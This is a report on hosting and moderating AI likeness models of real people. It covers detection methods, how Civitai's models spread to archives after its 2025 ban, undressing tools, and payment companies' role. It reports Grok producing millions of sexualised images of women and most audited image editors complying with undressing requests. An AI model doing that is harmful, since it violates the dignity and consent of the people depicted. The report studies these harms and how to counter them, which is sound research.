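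The researchers tested the method on 957 adapters that they had trained on seven kinds of subject, including faces, birds and scenes. Its average score was 0.976, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means the classifier always ranks an adapter of the right kind above the others. *W2T* (2026) also recovered attributes of the training data from the weights of adapters trained on celebrity faces.

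Neither result shows that a classifier can recognise a model of a real person. Africa and colleagues used computer-generated faces, grouped by apparent age, so their classifier could not have learned to tell a real person from an invented one. Detecting an attribute of a face also doesn't identify whose face it is.

A classifier can also score well by detecting training settings rather than content. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that sexual adapters on Civitai tended to have higher ranks and learning rates, so a classifier could do well just by measuring how much each adapter changes the model's weights. When they rescaled the adapters, the score of a classifier based on raw weights fell from 0.920 to 0.832. Their own method, which runs the adapted model on random noise and records its internal activity without producing a picture, rose from 0.924 to 0.943. A host that tests a detector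 only on its existing collection could easily mistake uploaders' usual settings for signs of content, and uploaders can change those settings.

The method closest to what a hub needs is SCOPE, which Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*. It starts with no name, trigger or photograph:

1. Software searches for words to which the adapter's corrections respond strongly, without generating pictures.
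2. It generates a few pictures from the best prompts, with and without the adapter.
3. It favours a prompt whose pictures resemble one another and those from the other good prompts, but differ from the base model's.
4. A moderator receives that prompt and its pictures.

For one film star's adapter, the prompt contained garbled versions of his first name and surname. Qiu and colleagues measured the distance between the recovered pictures and pictures of the true subject, and counted 0.3 or less as a match. For real people, the average distance was 0.078 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older base model. It rose to 0.224 when they replaced names with meaningless triggers during training, so the method still worked but less well. They also trained adapters to evade detection by SCOPE. Only 4% of those that could still reproduce their subject escaped, but the researchers tested only one kind of disguise.

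SCOPE has so far been shown to work only on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model. In the survey by Africa and colleagues, these two model families accounted for about 22% of adapters and Flux for 69%. SCOPE also generates pictures, which brings back some of the legal and ethical problems of test images. The pictures don't identify the person they show, and SCOPE recovered invented people as well as real ones. Moderators may recognise a film star, but they can't tell a private woman from someone who doesn't exist.

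Weight-reading may be more useful for finding altered copies. The directions that Africa and colleagues extracted hardly changed when they rescaled an adapter or stored it less precisely, though either change would stop a file hash from matching. A host could keep these directions for each likeness model it removes, already knowing whom the model depicted, and look for close matches among new uploads. The researchers tested whether the directions identified kinds of subject, but not whether they identified re-uploads of a particular model, so a host would first have to check how often models of different people had similar directions.

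### The same detector on two hubs

How useful a detector is also depends on how common likeness models are. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one catches 95% of likeness models and wrongly flags 2% of other models. If p is the share of models that are likeness models, the share of flags that are right is

0.95p / (0.95p + 0.02(1 − p))

The table applies these rates to Civitai's adapters in January 2025 and to two hypothetical sets of 100,000 models. The share of likeness models in each hypothetical set comes from Hawkins and colleagues, who found 11 among 3,872 Stable Diffusion variants on Hugging Face (0.28%) and 186 among 1,286 Flux variants (14.5%).

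| Collection | Models | Likeness models | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai's adapters | 221,304 | 33,804 | 32,114 | 3,750 | 90% |
| General hub, 0.28% likeness models | 100,000 | 280 | 266 | 1,994 | 12% |
| General hub, Flux only | 100,000 | 14,500 | 13,775 | 1,710 | 89% |

A specialised hub like the old Civitai could reasonably hold back every flagged upload and let the uploader appeal. On a general hub, nearly nine out of ten people blocked this way would have done nothing wrong, so the hub should instead use the flags to choose which models staff review. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 2,260 flagged models would take about 377 hours, compared with almost 16,700 hours for all 100,000.

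A general hub can make the detector's flags more accurate by first narrowing the search to groups of models where likeness models are common. They were almost as common among Flux adapters on Hugging Face as on Civitai. Flags become less accurate on a specialised hub that enforces a ban well, because fewer of its uploads are likeness models. If these fell to 1% of Civitai's uploads, only about a third of the same detector's flags would be right, and the site would have to rely more on human review.

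The assumed false-match rate of 2% may be too low, since PAIA's was about 5%. At that rate, with everything else unchanged, only 5% of the flags in the 0.28% case would be right.

### Models for child sexual abuse material

Civitai's record on models for making child sexual abuse material is the best available example of a hub trying to keep out a whole category of models. In April 2024, according to a Business Wire announcement, it joined Safety by Design, a programme run by Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human. Companies in the programme promise to reduce the risk that their AI products will help people make this material. For a hub, this includes assessing models before hosting them, checking those it already hosts and removing the harmful ones. Civitai also agreed to report its progress publicly every three months.

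Thorn's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (2024) divided the commitments into nine parts. It observed no gaps in Civitai's work on one, some progress on four and no start on two. The other two didn't apply. According to company figures in Thorn (2025), by January 2025 Civitai had blocked more than 400 uploads of models optimised for the material, removed 183 such models already on the site and banned 17,436 accounts for policy violations.

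Civitai also kept hashes of models it had removed, to stop people from uploading them again. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, used a hash list from Thorn to block problematic models. Hashes work well here because a model made for abusing children is unacceptable wherever it appears.

The 400 blocked uploads don't show what share of attempts Civitai caught, because nobody knows how many got through. In January 2025 Thorn still listed assessing new models before hosting them as work to be done. Civitai therefore probably caught most of the 400 by checking hashes, text or pictures, and could have missed a new model whose page looked innocent. Hawkins and colleagues could have missed such a model too, because they relied on names and descriptions.

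Portnoff and Simpson (2025), a newer report in *Safety by Design*, covers the year to April 2025. Like the earlier reports, it relies on figures reported by companies, which Thorn didn't audit. Thorn's *Safety by Design One Year of Progress* adds that companies together removed hundreds of models built to create child abuse imagery.

Detection has since improved, at least in research. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested their method on 126 adapters specialised for the material, which they accessed through authorised organisations. It detected all of them, and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary adapters for the two Stable Diffusion models and 4.21% for Flux. The sample was small, and the researchers warn against expecting near-perfect detection in practice.

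This success may not carry over to likeness models. The classifier checked for signs that someone had trained an adapter on abuse material, and a likeness adapter trained only on ordinary portraits would show no comparable signs. A face is lawful content, so finding one doesn't prove that a host should remove the file. Hosts can agree on a single list of child abuse models, but their rules about likenesses differ. Software may also be unable to distinguish a model that a woman published of herself from one that a stranger made of her.

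A total ban avoids the question of consent, but the host still has to distinguish real people from invented ones. A consent rule also needs information from outside the file, because if an uploader trained an adapter on 20 photographs of a woman, the weights would be the same whether or not she had agreed. Metaphysic, another company in Thorn's programme, makes realistic AI video for film studios and reports that its contracts require the studios to obtain consent from the people depicted. Civitai told Thorn that it had no training data to check, because it hosts other people's models.

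## Whether removal reduces supply or moves it

When a hub deletes its likeness models, some people will upload their saved copies to other sites, and others will turn to tools that don't need a likeness model. Civitai's ban of May 2025 is the best case to study, because the site had many of these models and removed them within days.

### Where Civitai's models went

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after it changed its policy, 404 Media reported in July 2025. The count came from a list compiled by Wagner and Cetinic, who in January had counted 33,804 adapters with a person-of-interest flag. New uploads probably explain part of the difference. If uploaders had continued to add almost 2,400 a month, as they did in December 2024, Civitai would have had about 43,000 by late May. The other 7,000 or so may be due to faster uploads, or to Civitai also deleting models without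 the flag.

Users began saving the models before the ban. They started organising on Discord, a chat service, earlier in May, when Civitai indicated that its content rules would have to change, and the effort grew quickly once it announced the ban. Two months later the Discord channel had hundreds of members, who were still finding deleted models and uploading them to Hugging Face. Civitai's warning was fair to uploaders who wanted to keep their own work, but it also gave other people time to copy it. A host could reduce this problem by turning off public downloads before announcing a ban, while letting uploaders retrieve their own files.

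The copies had uninformative names on Hugging Face, so the archivists kept a separate index. Visitors could look up a deleted model by its name, old Civitai address or file hash, and see sample pictures and links to the copies. Wagner and Cetinic's list had all three details for each deleted model. Maiberg looked up models from the list in the index and followed the links to more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

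Hugging Face could probably have found the same files without the index. If the archivists uploaded them unaltered, as their use of hashes suggests, the company only had to compare the hashes on the list with those of its own files.

The counts of 5,000 and 50,000 are both minimums, so their ratio, about 10%, does not measure the share of Civitai's likeness models that survived. Maiberg could find only copies that the archivists had indexed, so he would have missed files that other people uploaded independently or to other hosts.

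Most surviving copies are probably on people's own computers, where nobody can count them. People had downloaded each of Civitai's "Celebrity" models about 433 times on average by the end of 2024, based on the download total from Hawkins and colleagues. Even if people still have only one in a hundred of those downloads, the average model would have about four surviving copies.

The 10% figure is also a poor guide to how much people use the models. Archivists may save files that nobody wants, and a few popular files may account for most of the demand. If archivists saved the most popular models first, the 5,000 copies could account for far more than 10% of past downloads.

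Download figures for the copies would be much more informative. Civitai's "Celebrity" models averaged roughly 600,000 downloads a month over their first two years. Hugging Face publishes monthly downloads for individual models, so a researcher with a list of the copies could total their downloads and compare the result with Civitai's figure. The comparison would be rough, because archivists also download files to make further copies, but it would show whether people were using the archive on anything like the old scale.

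Tensor.Art was the obvious alternative for creators who wanted to keep publishing openly, since it had similar features and already attracted some of Civitai's popular uploaders. It remained an easy option for about seven weeks, until it announced its own "temporary" restriction on models of celebrities on July 11, 2025. 404 Media wrote that creators were "running out of easy hosting options". It is unclear how many likeness models moved to Tensor.Art before then.

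The later evidence is mostly about forums. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies online abuse and extremism, examined 109,972 posts from more than 30 platforms between December 2025 and early March 2026. Of these, 467 posts, mostly on 4chan, mentioned one model-hosting site, and 711 used the term "LoRA". Both are less than 1% of the total, but the collection covered discussion of sexual deepfakes in general, so these figures don't measure how many people used adapters. ISD also couldn't see into most private groups on Telegram, Discord and WhatsApp, where people could exchange files without a public trace.

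Some users may no longer need anyone else's files. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* describes people learning to make deepfake porn in private as the legal consequences of sharing it become more serious. Adapters that people train at home and never upload won't appear in any count of models.

### Why a ban might fail or succeed

Wagner and Cetinic conclude from the re-uploads that harmful models can "migrate rather than disappear", and that nobody can fully recall a model once a host has released it. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, divide the technology behind AI-generated intimate images into 11 categories, including models, apps, search engines and payment companies. They similarly argue that measures against a single model or app tend to fail because another soon replaces it.

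Maiberg was more optimistic when Civitai announced the ban. He wrote in 404 Media that the ban would "at least temporarily, significantly hamper" the making of non-consensual AI pornography. This is plausible because Civitai provided search, sample pictures and on-site generation as well as storage. The archivists' index replaced the search and the sample pictures, but only for people who knew about it. They still had to own or rent a computer that could run the model.

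The ban also reduced the incentive to make new models, since a file called "Test model" doesn't improve its maker's reputation. An archive of old models also becomes less useful over time. It doesn't include people who became famous after May 2025, and when users move to a better base model, someone has to retrain each person's adapter, which is quick for one model but would be a lot of work for 50,000.

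So a ban could easily reduce casual use while doing little to stop a determined user. But on forums, a few determined people make pictures for many others. ISD describes 4chan users who post a photograph with instructions and wait for somebody to fulfil the request. Other users admiringly call the people who do this "wizards". Someone who asks a wizard for a picture doesn't need to find a model or know what one is. A ban therefore protects people less than it would if everyone had to make their own pictures.

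Traffic to websites that digitally undress people in photographs gives some idea of how much search matters. ISD examined the traffic to the ten most visited of these sites from December 2025 to February 2026. About 52% of their 161 million visits were direct, from people who typed the address or used a bookmark. Another 25% came from search engines and 16% from links on other websites. If people found likeness models in similar ways, removing the models from an easily searchable site would have quickly affected a large minority of visits, while regular users would have had a reason to look for the new address. The undressing sites are much simpler to use than a model archive, though, so the comparison may understate how many people gave up.

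Civitai's traffic would be a poor measure of the ban's effect, because most of the site's models weren't made to reproduce real people. Civitai also changed its payment methods and other content rules around the same time, so even a large fall in visitors wouldn't show how many had come for likeness models.

### What happened when other sites closed

MrDeepFakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed on May 5, 2025, less than three weeks before Civitai's ban. It said a critical service provider had cut it off permanently. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against publishing intimate images without consent.

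Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated these two events as one and measured what happened on three other sites, 4chan and two pornography sites that they called Website A and Website B to avoid advertising them.

The researchers had to estimate how many posts the deepfake sections would have had without the events. They used a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of other sections of the same site:

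E(t) = w₁Y₁(t) + w₂Y₂(t) + … + wₙYₙ(t)

Here Y₁(t) to Yₙ(t) are the numbers of posts in week t in n other pornographic sections. The weights w₁ to wₙ are non-negative and add up to one. Software chooses them so that E(t) matches the number of posts in the deepfake section as closely as possible before the events. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual number of posts and E(t) after the events.

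To check whether a difference was unusual, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as though the events had affected that one instead. They then ranked the sections by how much worse the match became. These were the results for posts over the 23 weeks after the House vote:

| Section | Average difference in posts a week | Rank of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
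| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 |

Posting rose on 4chan, in Website A's deepfake section, and in Website B's AI section. The changes in Website B's other two sections were not unusual. The 4chan result is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because with only ten sections to compare, 4chan would rank first by chance one time in ten.

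Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro interpret the results mainly as activity moving between sites, though they also point to overall growth. Judging by their figures, growth appears to have been the larger part. MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts with pictures or videos over about seven years, or roughly 134 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that many posts a week. It also gained about 111 newly active contributors a week, or some 2,560 over the 23 weeks, compared with 1,880 people who had ever contributed to MrDeepFakes. Some of the 2,560 are probably repeats, since anyone who returned after two months without posting counted as newly active. People who had only watched videos on MrDeepFakes may also have started posting elsewhere. Even so, it seems unlikely that most of the increase came from one closed site.

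A more likely explanation is that AI tools were improving and gaining users. The synthetic control can't remove this effect, because a better image generator increases deepfake posts without changing the number of posts about ordinary pornography. The timing also makes the cause harder to identify, since Website A's increase began in mid-March, around a deadline under the UK's Online Safety Act, and 4chan was offline for 11 days in April.

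The study still counts against any claim that Civitai's ban caused a general fall in sexual deepfakes. It ran until the end of September 2025, more than four months after the ban. Website A is the most relevant of the three sites because its deepfake section allows only deepfakes of people the site considers well known, who are similar to the people most likely to have had a model on Civitai. Posting there over the whole period was well above the estimate. However, the researchers counted posts, not models, so posting might have risen even faster if Civitai had kept its models.

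A forum is also easier to replace than a hub. People who want to share finished pictures can use any site that accepts uploads, while a hub has to store large files and help people find them. Closing MrDeepFakes forced all its users to go elsewhere or stop. Civitai stayed open, so someone who had occasionally made pictures of an actress could keep using it to make pictures of invented people.

Earlier closures have had mixed results. Reddit banned a deepfake community with more than 90,000 subscribers in February 2018, and MrDeepFakes opened about a week later. Ding and colleagues report that many of the community's members moved there. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research on two large sex-advertising sites that shut in 2018 after the US Congress passed laws against sex trafficking. Within months, advertisements and visits had increased on sites outside US jurisdiction. They also cite studies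 in which banning a community reduced activity and abusive language on the original platform. A ban can therefore improve a site even if some of its users continue elsewhere.

A more recent closure could provide another test. *12 celebrity deepfake websites seized by Manhattan DA* (Bradbury, 2026) reported that prosecutors took offline a group of sites with videos of about 1,200 people. Those sites also shared finished material, so even a good study of their closure would provide only indirect evidence about models.

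The best evidence that inconvenience reduces use comes from Grok, a chatbot made by xAI. Users of the social network X could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to undress her, without leaving the site. Grok generated about three million sexualised images between the last week of 2025 and the first week of 2026, according to 404 Media's *The Most Dejected I've Ever Felt*, or nearly 9,000 an hour if that period was about two weeks. Fortune (2026) gave an average of 79 new undressing images an hour for five other leading websites for sexual deepfakes. "Sexualised" is a broader category than "undressing", so the true difference is smaller than these numbers suggest, but probably still very large.

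X limited the feature to paying users on January 9, 2026, and added safeguards against undressing on January 14. ISD counted more than 428,000 posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance between November and the end of March. Most were posted between late December and January 11. The number fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, by which time Grok seemed to have stopped complying.

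The restrictions may not have caused all of this large fall. The peak coincided with heavy news coverage, and some people would have lost interest anyway. ISD also counted only requests to Grok, so people who switched to another tool would look the same as people who stopped. Even so, some of those who had typed a casual request under a stranger's photograph probably didn't go on to find a specialist website.

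### Tools that need one photograph

A model-sharing site could delete every likeness model and still offer an image editor that, like Grok, needs only one photograph of a person. Bouchaud and Semenzin's audit for AI Forensics, published in July 2026, examined the image editors on Hugging Face in three parts, each with a different method.

The first part was the code review that found checks on outputs in only 3% of the most-liked Spaces producing images or video. These checks were usually a standard filter that comes with Stable Diffusion. The audit doesn't give the number of Spaces behind the 3%. The researchers collected up to 100 Spaces for each of 14 kinds of generative task, or at most 1,400 in total, so the 3% represents at most 42 Spaces and probably fewer.

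The researchers then tested whether the nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces would undress someone. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a short request for the same person topless. Seven complied. The sample is small, but these were prominent editors and the researchers didn't try to disguise the request. The other two might have complied if the request had been worded differently.

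Finally, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces and recorded users' requests for a week. The Spaces always returned an error message instead of a picture. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. They classified the requests with an AI model and checked a subset by hand.

The percentages are easy to misread because they have different denominators. The numbers in the last column are calculated from the percentages:

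| Finding | Share | Out of | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual request | 73% | All 1,081 requests | 789 |
| Request to undress or sexualise the person in the picture | 83% | Sexual requests | 655 |
| The person was a woman | 95% | Requests to undress or sexualise | 622 |
| The person was a minor | 6.7% | Sexual requests | 53 |
| The person was recognisable | 3.6% | All 1,081 requests | 39 |

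About 61% of all requests were attempts to undress or sexualise someone in a picture, and about 5% were sexual requests involving a minor.

The 73% is a doubtful lower bound, though Bouchaud and Semenzin call it one because they hadn't advertised their Spaces as sexual. Someone who gets an error message may reword the request and try again, and the researchers kept no information that would let them count people instead of requests. Many well-known image editors refuse sexual requests, so people who want them have more reason to try an unfamiliar Space than people who want to remove a background. The result is good evidence about what people wanted from these Spaces, but not about image editing in general. The researchers also couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people.

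Specialist websites offer the same service to a much larger audience. ISD found 181 sites where a visitor could upload a photograph and receive a sexual image or video. Together they had more than 40 million visitors a month, though that total may count people more than once if they used several sites. Many sites offered a few pictures free, then charged as little as a dollar per picture. Removing one site may achieve little, because its operator often has others. When ISD looked closely at 28 of the sites, it found at least 12 groups of sites that each appeared to have a single operator.

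These services were already popular long before Civitai's ban. An investigation by the research company Graphika, cited by ISD, found that 34 providers had more than 24 million visitors in a single month in 2023. So their later growth doesn't show that the ban pushed people towards them. Someone who wanted a sexual picture of a classmate had probably used one of these sites from the start, because Civitai was unlikely to have a model of her.

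Unlike the host of a likeness model, the host of an online editor can test it with a single artificial photograph and get a result that applies to almost anyone whose picture a user might upload. In August 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin announced a prototype that runs this test automatically and had already identified Spaces on Hugging Face that could produce such images. Hugging Face could use a similar test to decide whether to block an editor or require a filter, without knowing who any of the victims are. Users can avoid a filter on a Space if they can download the editing model and run it elsewhere, so a host that wanted to prevent this would also have to consider the model file.

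### What likeness models still offer

An image editor working from one photograph has to fill in whatever the photograph doesn't show, such as the person's profile or smile. A likeness model is trained on 20 or more pictures, so it can usually produce a more consistent face across different angles and expressions. That consistency matters most to someone who wants hundreds of pictures of the same actress, and very little to someone who wants one picture of a neighbour.

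An adapter also gives its user more control. Ghosh and colleagues note that people used LoRA adapters on Civitai to control details such as body position, and could reuse them long after the original request. Users pay no fee to make pictures at home with an adapter or a downloadable editor, but many commercial undressing services charge for each picture.

These advantages help explain why people continued to exchange adapters after the ban, even though simpler tools were easy to find. They were still trading them on 4chan in late 2025, and one post in ISD's collection praised a LoRA-based tool for matching lip movements to individual speech sounds in video. Editing tools that work well from several photographs at once would remove much of the adapters' advantage in consistency.

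## Whether payment companies should set the rules

Civitai removed its likeness models in the same week it lost the ability to take card payments. Journalists and researchers had criticised the models since 2023, and Civitai had responded with filters, notices and a ban on bounties for real people, but kept the models. Payment companies seem to have got them removed when critics could not. But these companies are private firms that restrict a lot of lawful material and rarely explain their decisions.

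### How the card networks' rules reach a site

Someone who buys Buzz by card sees only a checkout page, but several companies stand behind it:

- The card network, usually Visa or Mastercard, connects the buyer's bank with the seller's and writes the rules for both.
- The acquiring bank, or acquirer, belongs to the network. It collects money for merchants and answers to the network for what they sell.
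- The payment processor runs the checkout, and often recruits and vets merchants on the acquirer's behalf.
- The merchant is the site making the sale.

Some companies combine several of these jobs. Civitai moved to one such payment provider, Paddle, in August 2024 (Civitai, *Paddle*, 2024). Paddle is a "merchant of record", which means it is legally the seller and takes on much of the risk if the product causes trouble.

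The network contracts with the acquirer, so it usually has no direct dealings with a site like Civitai. If a merchant breaks a rule, the network can fine the acquirer. The acquirer passes the cost to the processor, which tries to recover it from the merchant. Each company therefore has a reason to be stricter than the one above it.

The *Visa Core Rules* forbids using Visa's brand to sell several kinds of material, including depictions of incest, bestiality, and rape or other non-consensual sexual behaviour. The ban covers computer-generated images and cartoons as well as photographs. Mastercard's rule 5.12.7 similarly forbids "illegal or brand-damaging" transactions. It lets Mastercard decide what damages the brand, and its examples include images of non-consensual sexual behaviour.

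Both networks allow ordinary pornography, but they treat sites that sell it as high-risk merchants, which acquirers have to register and watch more closely. Since October 2021, Mastercard has also required acquirers to make sure that adult sites do the following:

- Verify the age and identity of everyone who uploads content or appears in it.
- Review content before publishing it.
- Deal with complaints about illegal or non-consensual content within seven business days.
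- Let anyone depicted ask for removal.

Mastercard wrote these conditions for sites that publish photographs and videos. They fit a model-sharing hub badly, because a sexual picture that someone makes with an adapter may never appear there. But they suggest why an acquirer might worry more about a site with both pornography and likeness models than about a site with only one. When a site has both, users can easily combine them, and nobody has checked whether the person depicted agreed.

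### Why a processor may drop the whole site

A payment processor could stop serving Civitai, but it couldn't decline only the payments that led to abuse. It could see that a customer was buying 5,000 Buzz, but not whether the customer would spend them on a landscape or a sexual picture of an actress. Users could also download most likeness models for free, so there was often no payment to block.

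A payment processor may earn too little from Civitai to justify much effort to find a better answer. Civitai (2025) reported that 29,500 people bought Buzz in April 2025. If, for illustration, each of them spent $15 and the processor kept 1% as profit, it would earn about $4,400 a month, or $53,000 a year. A $200,000 penalty would cancel almost four years of that profit. If the processor thought the chance of such a penalty was above about 27% a year, it would expect to lose money on Civitai even before paying anyone to look at the site's content.

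Processors that specialise in high-risk merchants charge higher fees, so they can accept more of this risk. They still depend on an acquirer and have to follow the networks' rules. An acquirer that drops a merchant for a serious breach may also have to add it to Mastercard's list of terminated merchants, which other acquirers check. A site therefore has a strong reason to meet its processor's demands before the processor drops it.

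### Civitai from January to October 2025

Payment processors first pressed Civitai over sexual content in general. In October 2025, Civitai told its users that the processors had told it in January to remove all such content or lose the ability to process payments. It wrote that they had not asked it to moderate better or to reduce the amount. Civitai didn't mention models of real people in its account of the ultimatum.

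In April, Civitai offered much less than the processors had demanded. It banned depictions of incest and self-harm, and of fetishes involving urine, vomit, menstruation or diapers. 404 Media reported that Civitai also banned pictures of firearms pointed at people, and of "mind-altered states" such as hypnosis. Civitai left models of real people up, but stopped their creators from earning money on them and made the models harder to find. In a later post about its moderation software, Civitai confirmed that it had added several content categories in April "to meet the needs of payment processors".

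These changes weren't enough to keep Civitai's card processor. On May 20, 2025, the company told users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* that the processor would stop serving it that Friday. Civitai didn't name the processor, and attributed the decision to a policy of treating AI image sites as high risk, especially those with mature content from users, "even when it's legal and moderated". 404 Media reported in *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* that users would no longer be able to buy Buzz or start new memberships.

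Some users asked why Civitai kept the April restrictions when they had failed to save its card payments. Civitai answered that it had needed the restrictions even to start talks with specialist processors, and that dropping them would end any chance of accepting cards again.

The processor left on May 22, a day early and, according to Civitai, without warning. Civitai announced its ban on models of real people the same day. It called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish the removal that week to prepare for their service. The old processor had evidently objected to mature content on an AI site, while the specialists were apparently willing to talk to a site with mature content unless it also had models of real people. This is roughly what one would expect from Mastercard's rules on consent. However, only Civitai has described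 these talks, and the specialists also seem to have insisted on the fetish bans.

Civitai expected to have card payments again in June. It sold annual memberships and large packs of Buzz before the deadline, and planned to accept cryptocurrency and direct bank transfers in the meantime. It also warned model makers that their payments would probably shrink, because it based those payments on the previous month's revenue. The cut-off therefore cost people money even if they had never made a model of a real person.

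By October, the main site still had no conventional card payments. Civitai said it was relying on gift cards and cryptocurrency experiments, and reported that the number of people buying Buzz had fallen 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. The lack of card payments may not explain the whole fall, since some buyers may have left because of the new content rules or the loss of the likeness models.

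The ban on real people did not achieve its stated purpose, at least for Civitai, the site that had both mature content and most of the users. Civitai regained card payments only by separating its sexual content from the rest. In October 2025 it began selling a new currency, Green Buzz, through Stripe for use on its safe-for-work site.

### How Civitai takes payment now

Since the sites split in April 2026, the safe-for-work civitai.com has taken cards, while the mature site, civitai.red, accepts only cryptocurrency, according to Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*. Sogni is a competitor that advertises its own card payments on the same page, so it has a reason to stress the difference. But its description is consistent with Civitai's release notes, collected by Releasebot, which mention both card-paying members and a screen for depositing cryptocurrency. Until September 2026 that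 screen sometimes didn't show the minimum deposit, and users can't recover a deposit that is too small. Many people who would have paid by card probably don't go to the trouble of paying with cryptocurrency.

Civitai keeps payments for mature pictures separate by reserving Yellow Buzz for them, and since October 2025 even the free Blue Buzz has paid only for safe-for-work ones. At first Civitai told users who made only sexual content that they could still train LoRA adapters with Blue Buzz, because it considered training safe-for-work "infrastructure". A year later its training tool was warning users that they might be charged in Yellow Buzz if their training data included mature pictures. Someone training an adapter on ordinary portraits would presumably not see the warning, whatever they planned to make with it.

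The mature site, civitai.red, no longer takes cards, so it also provides a rough test of which rules depended on card payments. In September 2026 Civitai dropped the site's rule against sexual content in a "mind-altered state", which it had introduced in April 2025, though it still prohibited non-consent and drugs in sexual content. The ban on real people apparently remains. If card companies had been the only reason for that ban, Civitai could have lifted it there too. New laws are the most likely reason it didn't. Civitai may also still hope to accept cards on the site, or may not want the models back.

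### Tensor.Art

Tensor.Art also cited pressure from payment processors when it announced on July 11, 2025, that it was "temporarily" restricting models, tools and posts that involved pornography or real-world celebrities. 404 Media saw this as another case of processors acting as the "ultimate arbiter" of what people can easily publish online.

Tensor.Art also restricted pornography and celebrity models together. The restriction covered both a pornographic model of an invented person and a model that made modest pictures of an actress. Tensor.Art described the restriction as temporary, which suggests that the site saw it as a condition of getting payments rather than a change in its view of consent. It is unclear how much of the restriction still applies.

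Two similar sites changed their rules within two months, which makes it less likely that Civitai was only using payment processors as an excuse. But both sites may have dealt with the same processors or had the same worries about new laws, so the two changes don't count as independent evidence.

### What the timing can show

Civitai attributed its ban to payment companies and new laws. 404 Media agreed about the payment companies but said its own reporting had also added pressure. These three causes are hard to separate because all were present in May 2025 and each could have contributed to the ban by influencing the others.

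Civitai's talks with payment companies explain the timing of the ban better than the law does. President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on May 19, three days before the ban, but the act gave sites a year to set up the removal process it required. Civitai had begun restricting real-person content in April, before the House passed the bill. It may have been preparing for a law it expected, but nothing in the law required it to finish the removal that week.

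Press reporting alone was not enough to get the models removed. 404 Media published its first major investigation of Civitai in August 2023, and the models stayed up for another 21 months. But reporting could influence Civitai through one of its suppliers, as when OctoML dropped the site after an article in December 2023. Payment companies may also have learned about the site from press reports. Finding out would require their internal correspondence, or at least a statement about what prompted the January ultimatum.

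Civitai's explanation also benefited the company, because users angry about losing celebrity models could blame a processor and Civitai never had to say that the models had been wrong. But Civitai went without card payments for months, so it is unlikely to have invented the threat from processors. The most plausible account is that payments determined when the ban came, and that laws and bad publicity made Civitai and its prospective processors more willing to accept it.

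The comparison with OctoML also helps explain why payments had so much influence. Civitai announced a possible replacement for OctoML within days. Many companies rent out graphics cards, and they don't have to follow one another's content rules, whereas nearly all card processors have to follow Visa's and Mastercard's.

### The case for payment pressure

Defenders of the payment companies' role can point out that Civitai went from hiding models of real people to deleting them in about four weeks, or four months counting from the January ultimatum. It deleted at least 50,000 models. None of the women depicted had to find a model of herself, prove her identity or hire a lawyer. Many copies survived elsewhere, but 404 Media, a longtime critic of Civitai, called the ban a major blow to non-consensual AI pornography.

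Payment companies can also act across borders, which matters when the site, the uploader and the person depicted are in different countries. There is no obvious reason a company should have to earn fees from a business it thinks harms people. Refusing to process the payments reduces the profit without preventing anyone from publishing.

In August 2025, the attorneys general of 47 US states and territories wrote to companies including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, urging them to stop serving sellers connected with tools for making non-consensual deepfakes. This weakens the objection that payment companies are acting without any public support. But the letter isn't legally binding, and officials who persuade a company to drop a merchant don't have to prove their case in court. The federal government also pushed in the opposite direction that month, when President Trump signed an order against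 banks that refuse customers because of political objections to their lawful business.

Pornhub is probably the best precedent for those who defend letting payment companies set the rules. In December 2020, after a *New York Times* column about videos of rape and child abuse on the site, Visa and Mastercard blocked their cards there. Within days Pornhub removed every video from uploaders it had not verified, which was most of its collection. This removed lawful videos too, but their makers could return by proving who they were. Civitai's ban on models of real people gave uploaders no such way to return, even if they had made models of themselves.

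### The case against it

Critics object mainly that sites remove so much other material along with the abusive material. In a single announcement in April 2025, Civitai restricted models of real people and banned pictures of adults in diapers. The first rule protects people who never agreed to have their likeness used, but a generated picture of an invented adult has no such victim, however unpleasant most people find it. Payment companies had reason to object to both because either could embarrass them.

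Payment processors' incentives lead them to tend to block too much, even if everyone who works there has sensible views about free speech. A processor that keeps a bad merchant may pay a penalty and be named in the news. If it drops a harmless one, it loses a small amount in fees, and most of the harm falls on the merchant's users.

A dispute over adult games in July 2025 showed how hard it can be to find out who made a decision. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, had asked payment companies to stop serving shops that sold games about rape and incest. Valve, which runs the game shop Steam, removed some adult games and added a rule against content that might break the standards of its payment processors and card networks. Itch.io, a shop used by small developers, had no time to review its adult games one by one, so it hid them all from search without warning their developers.

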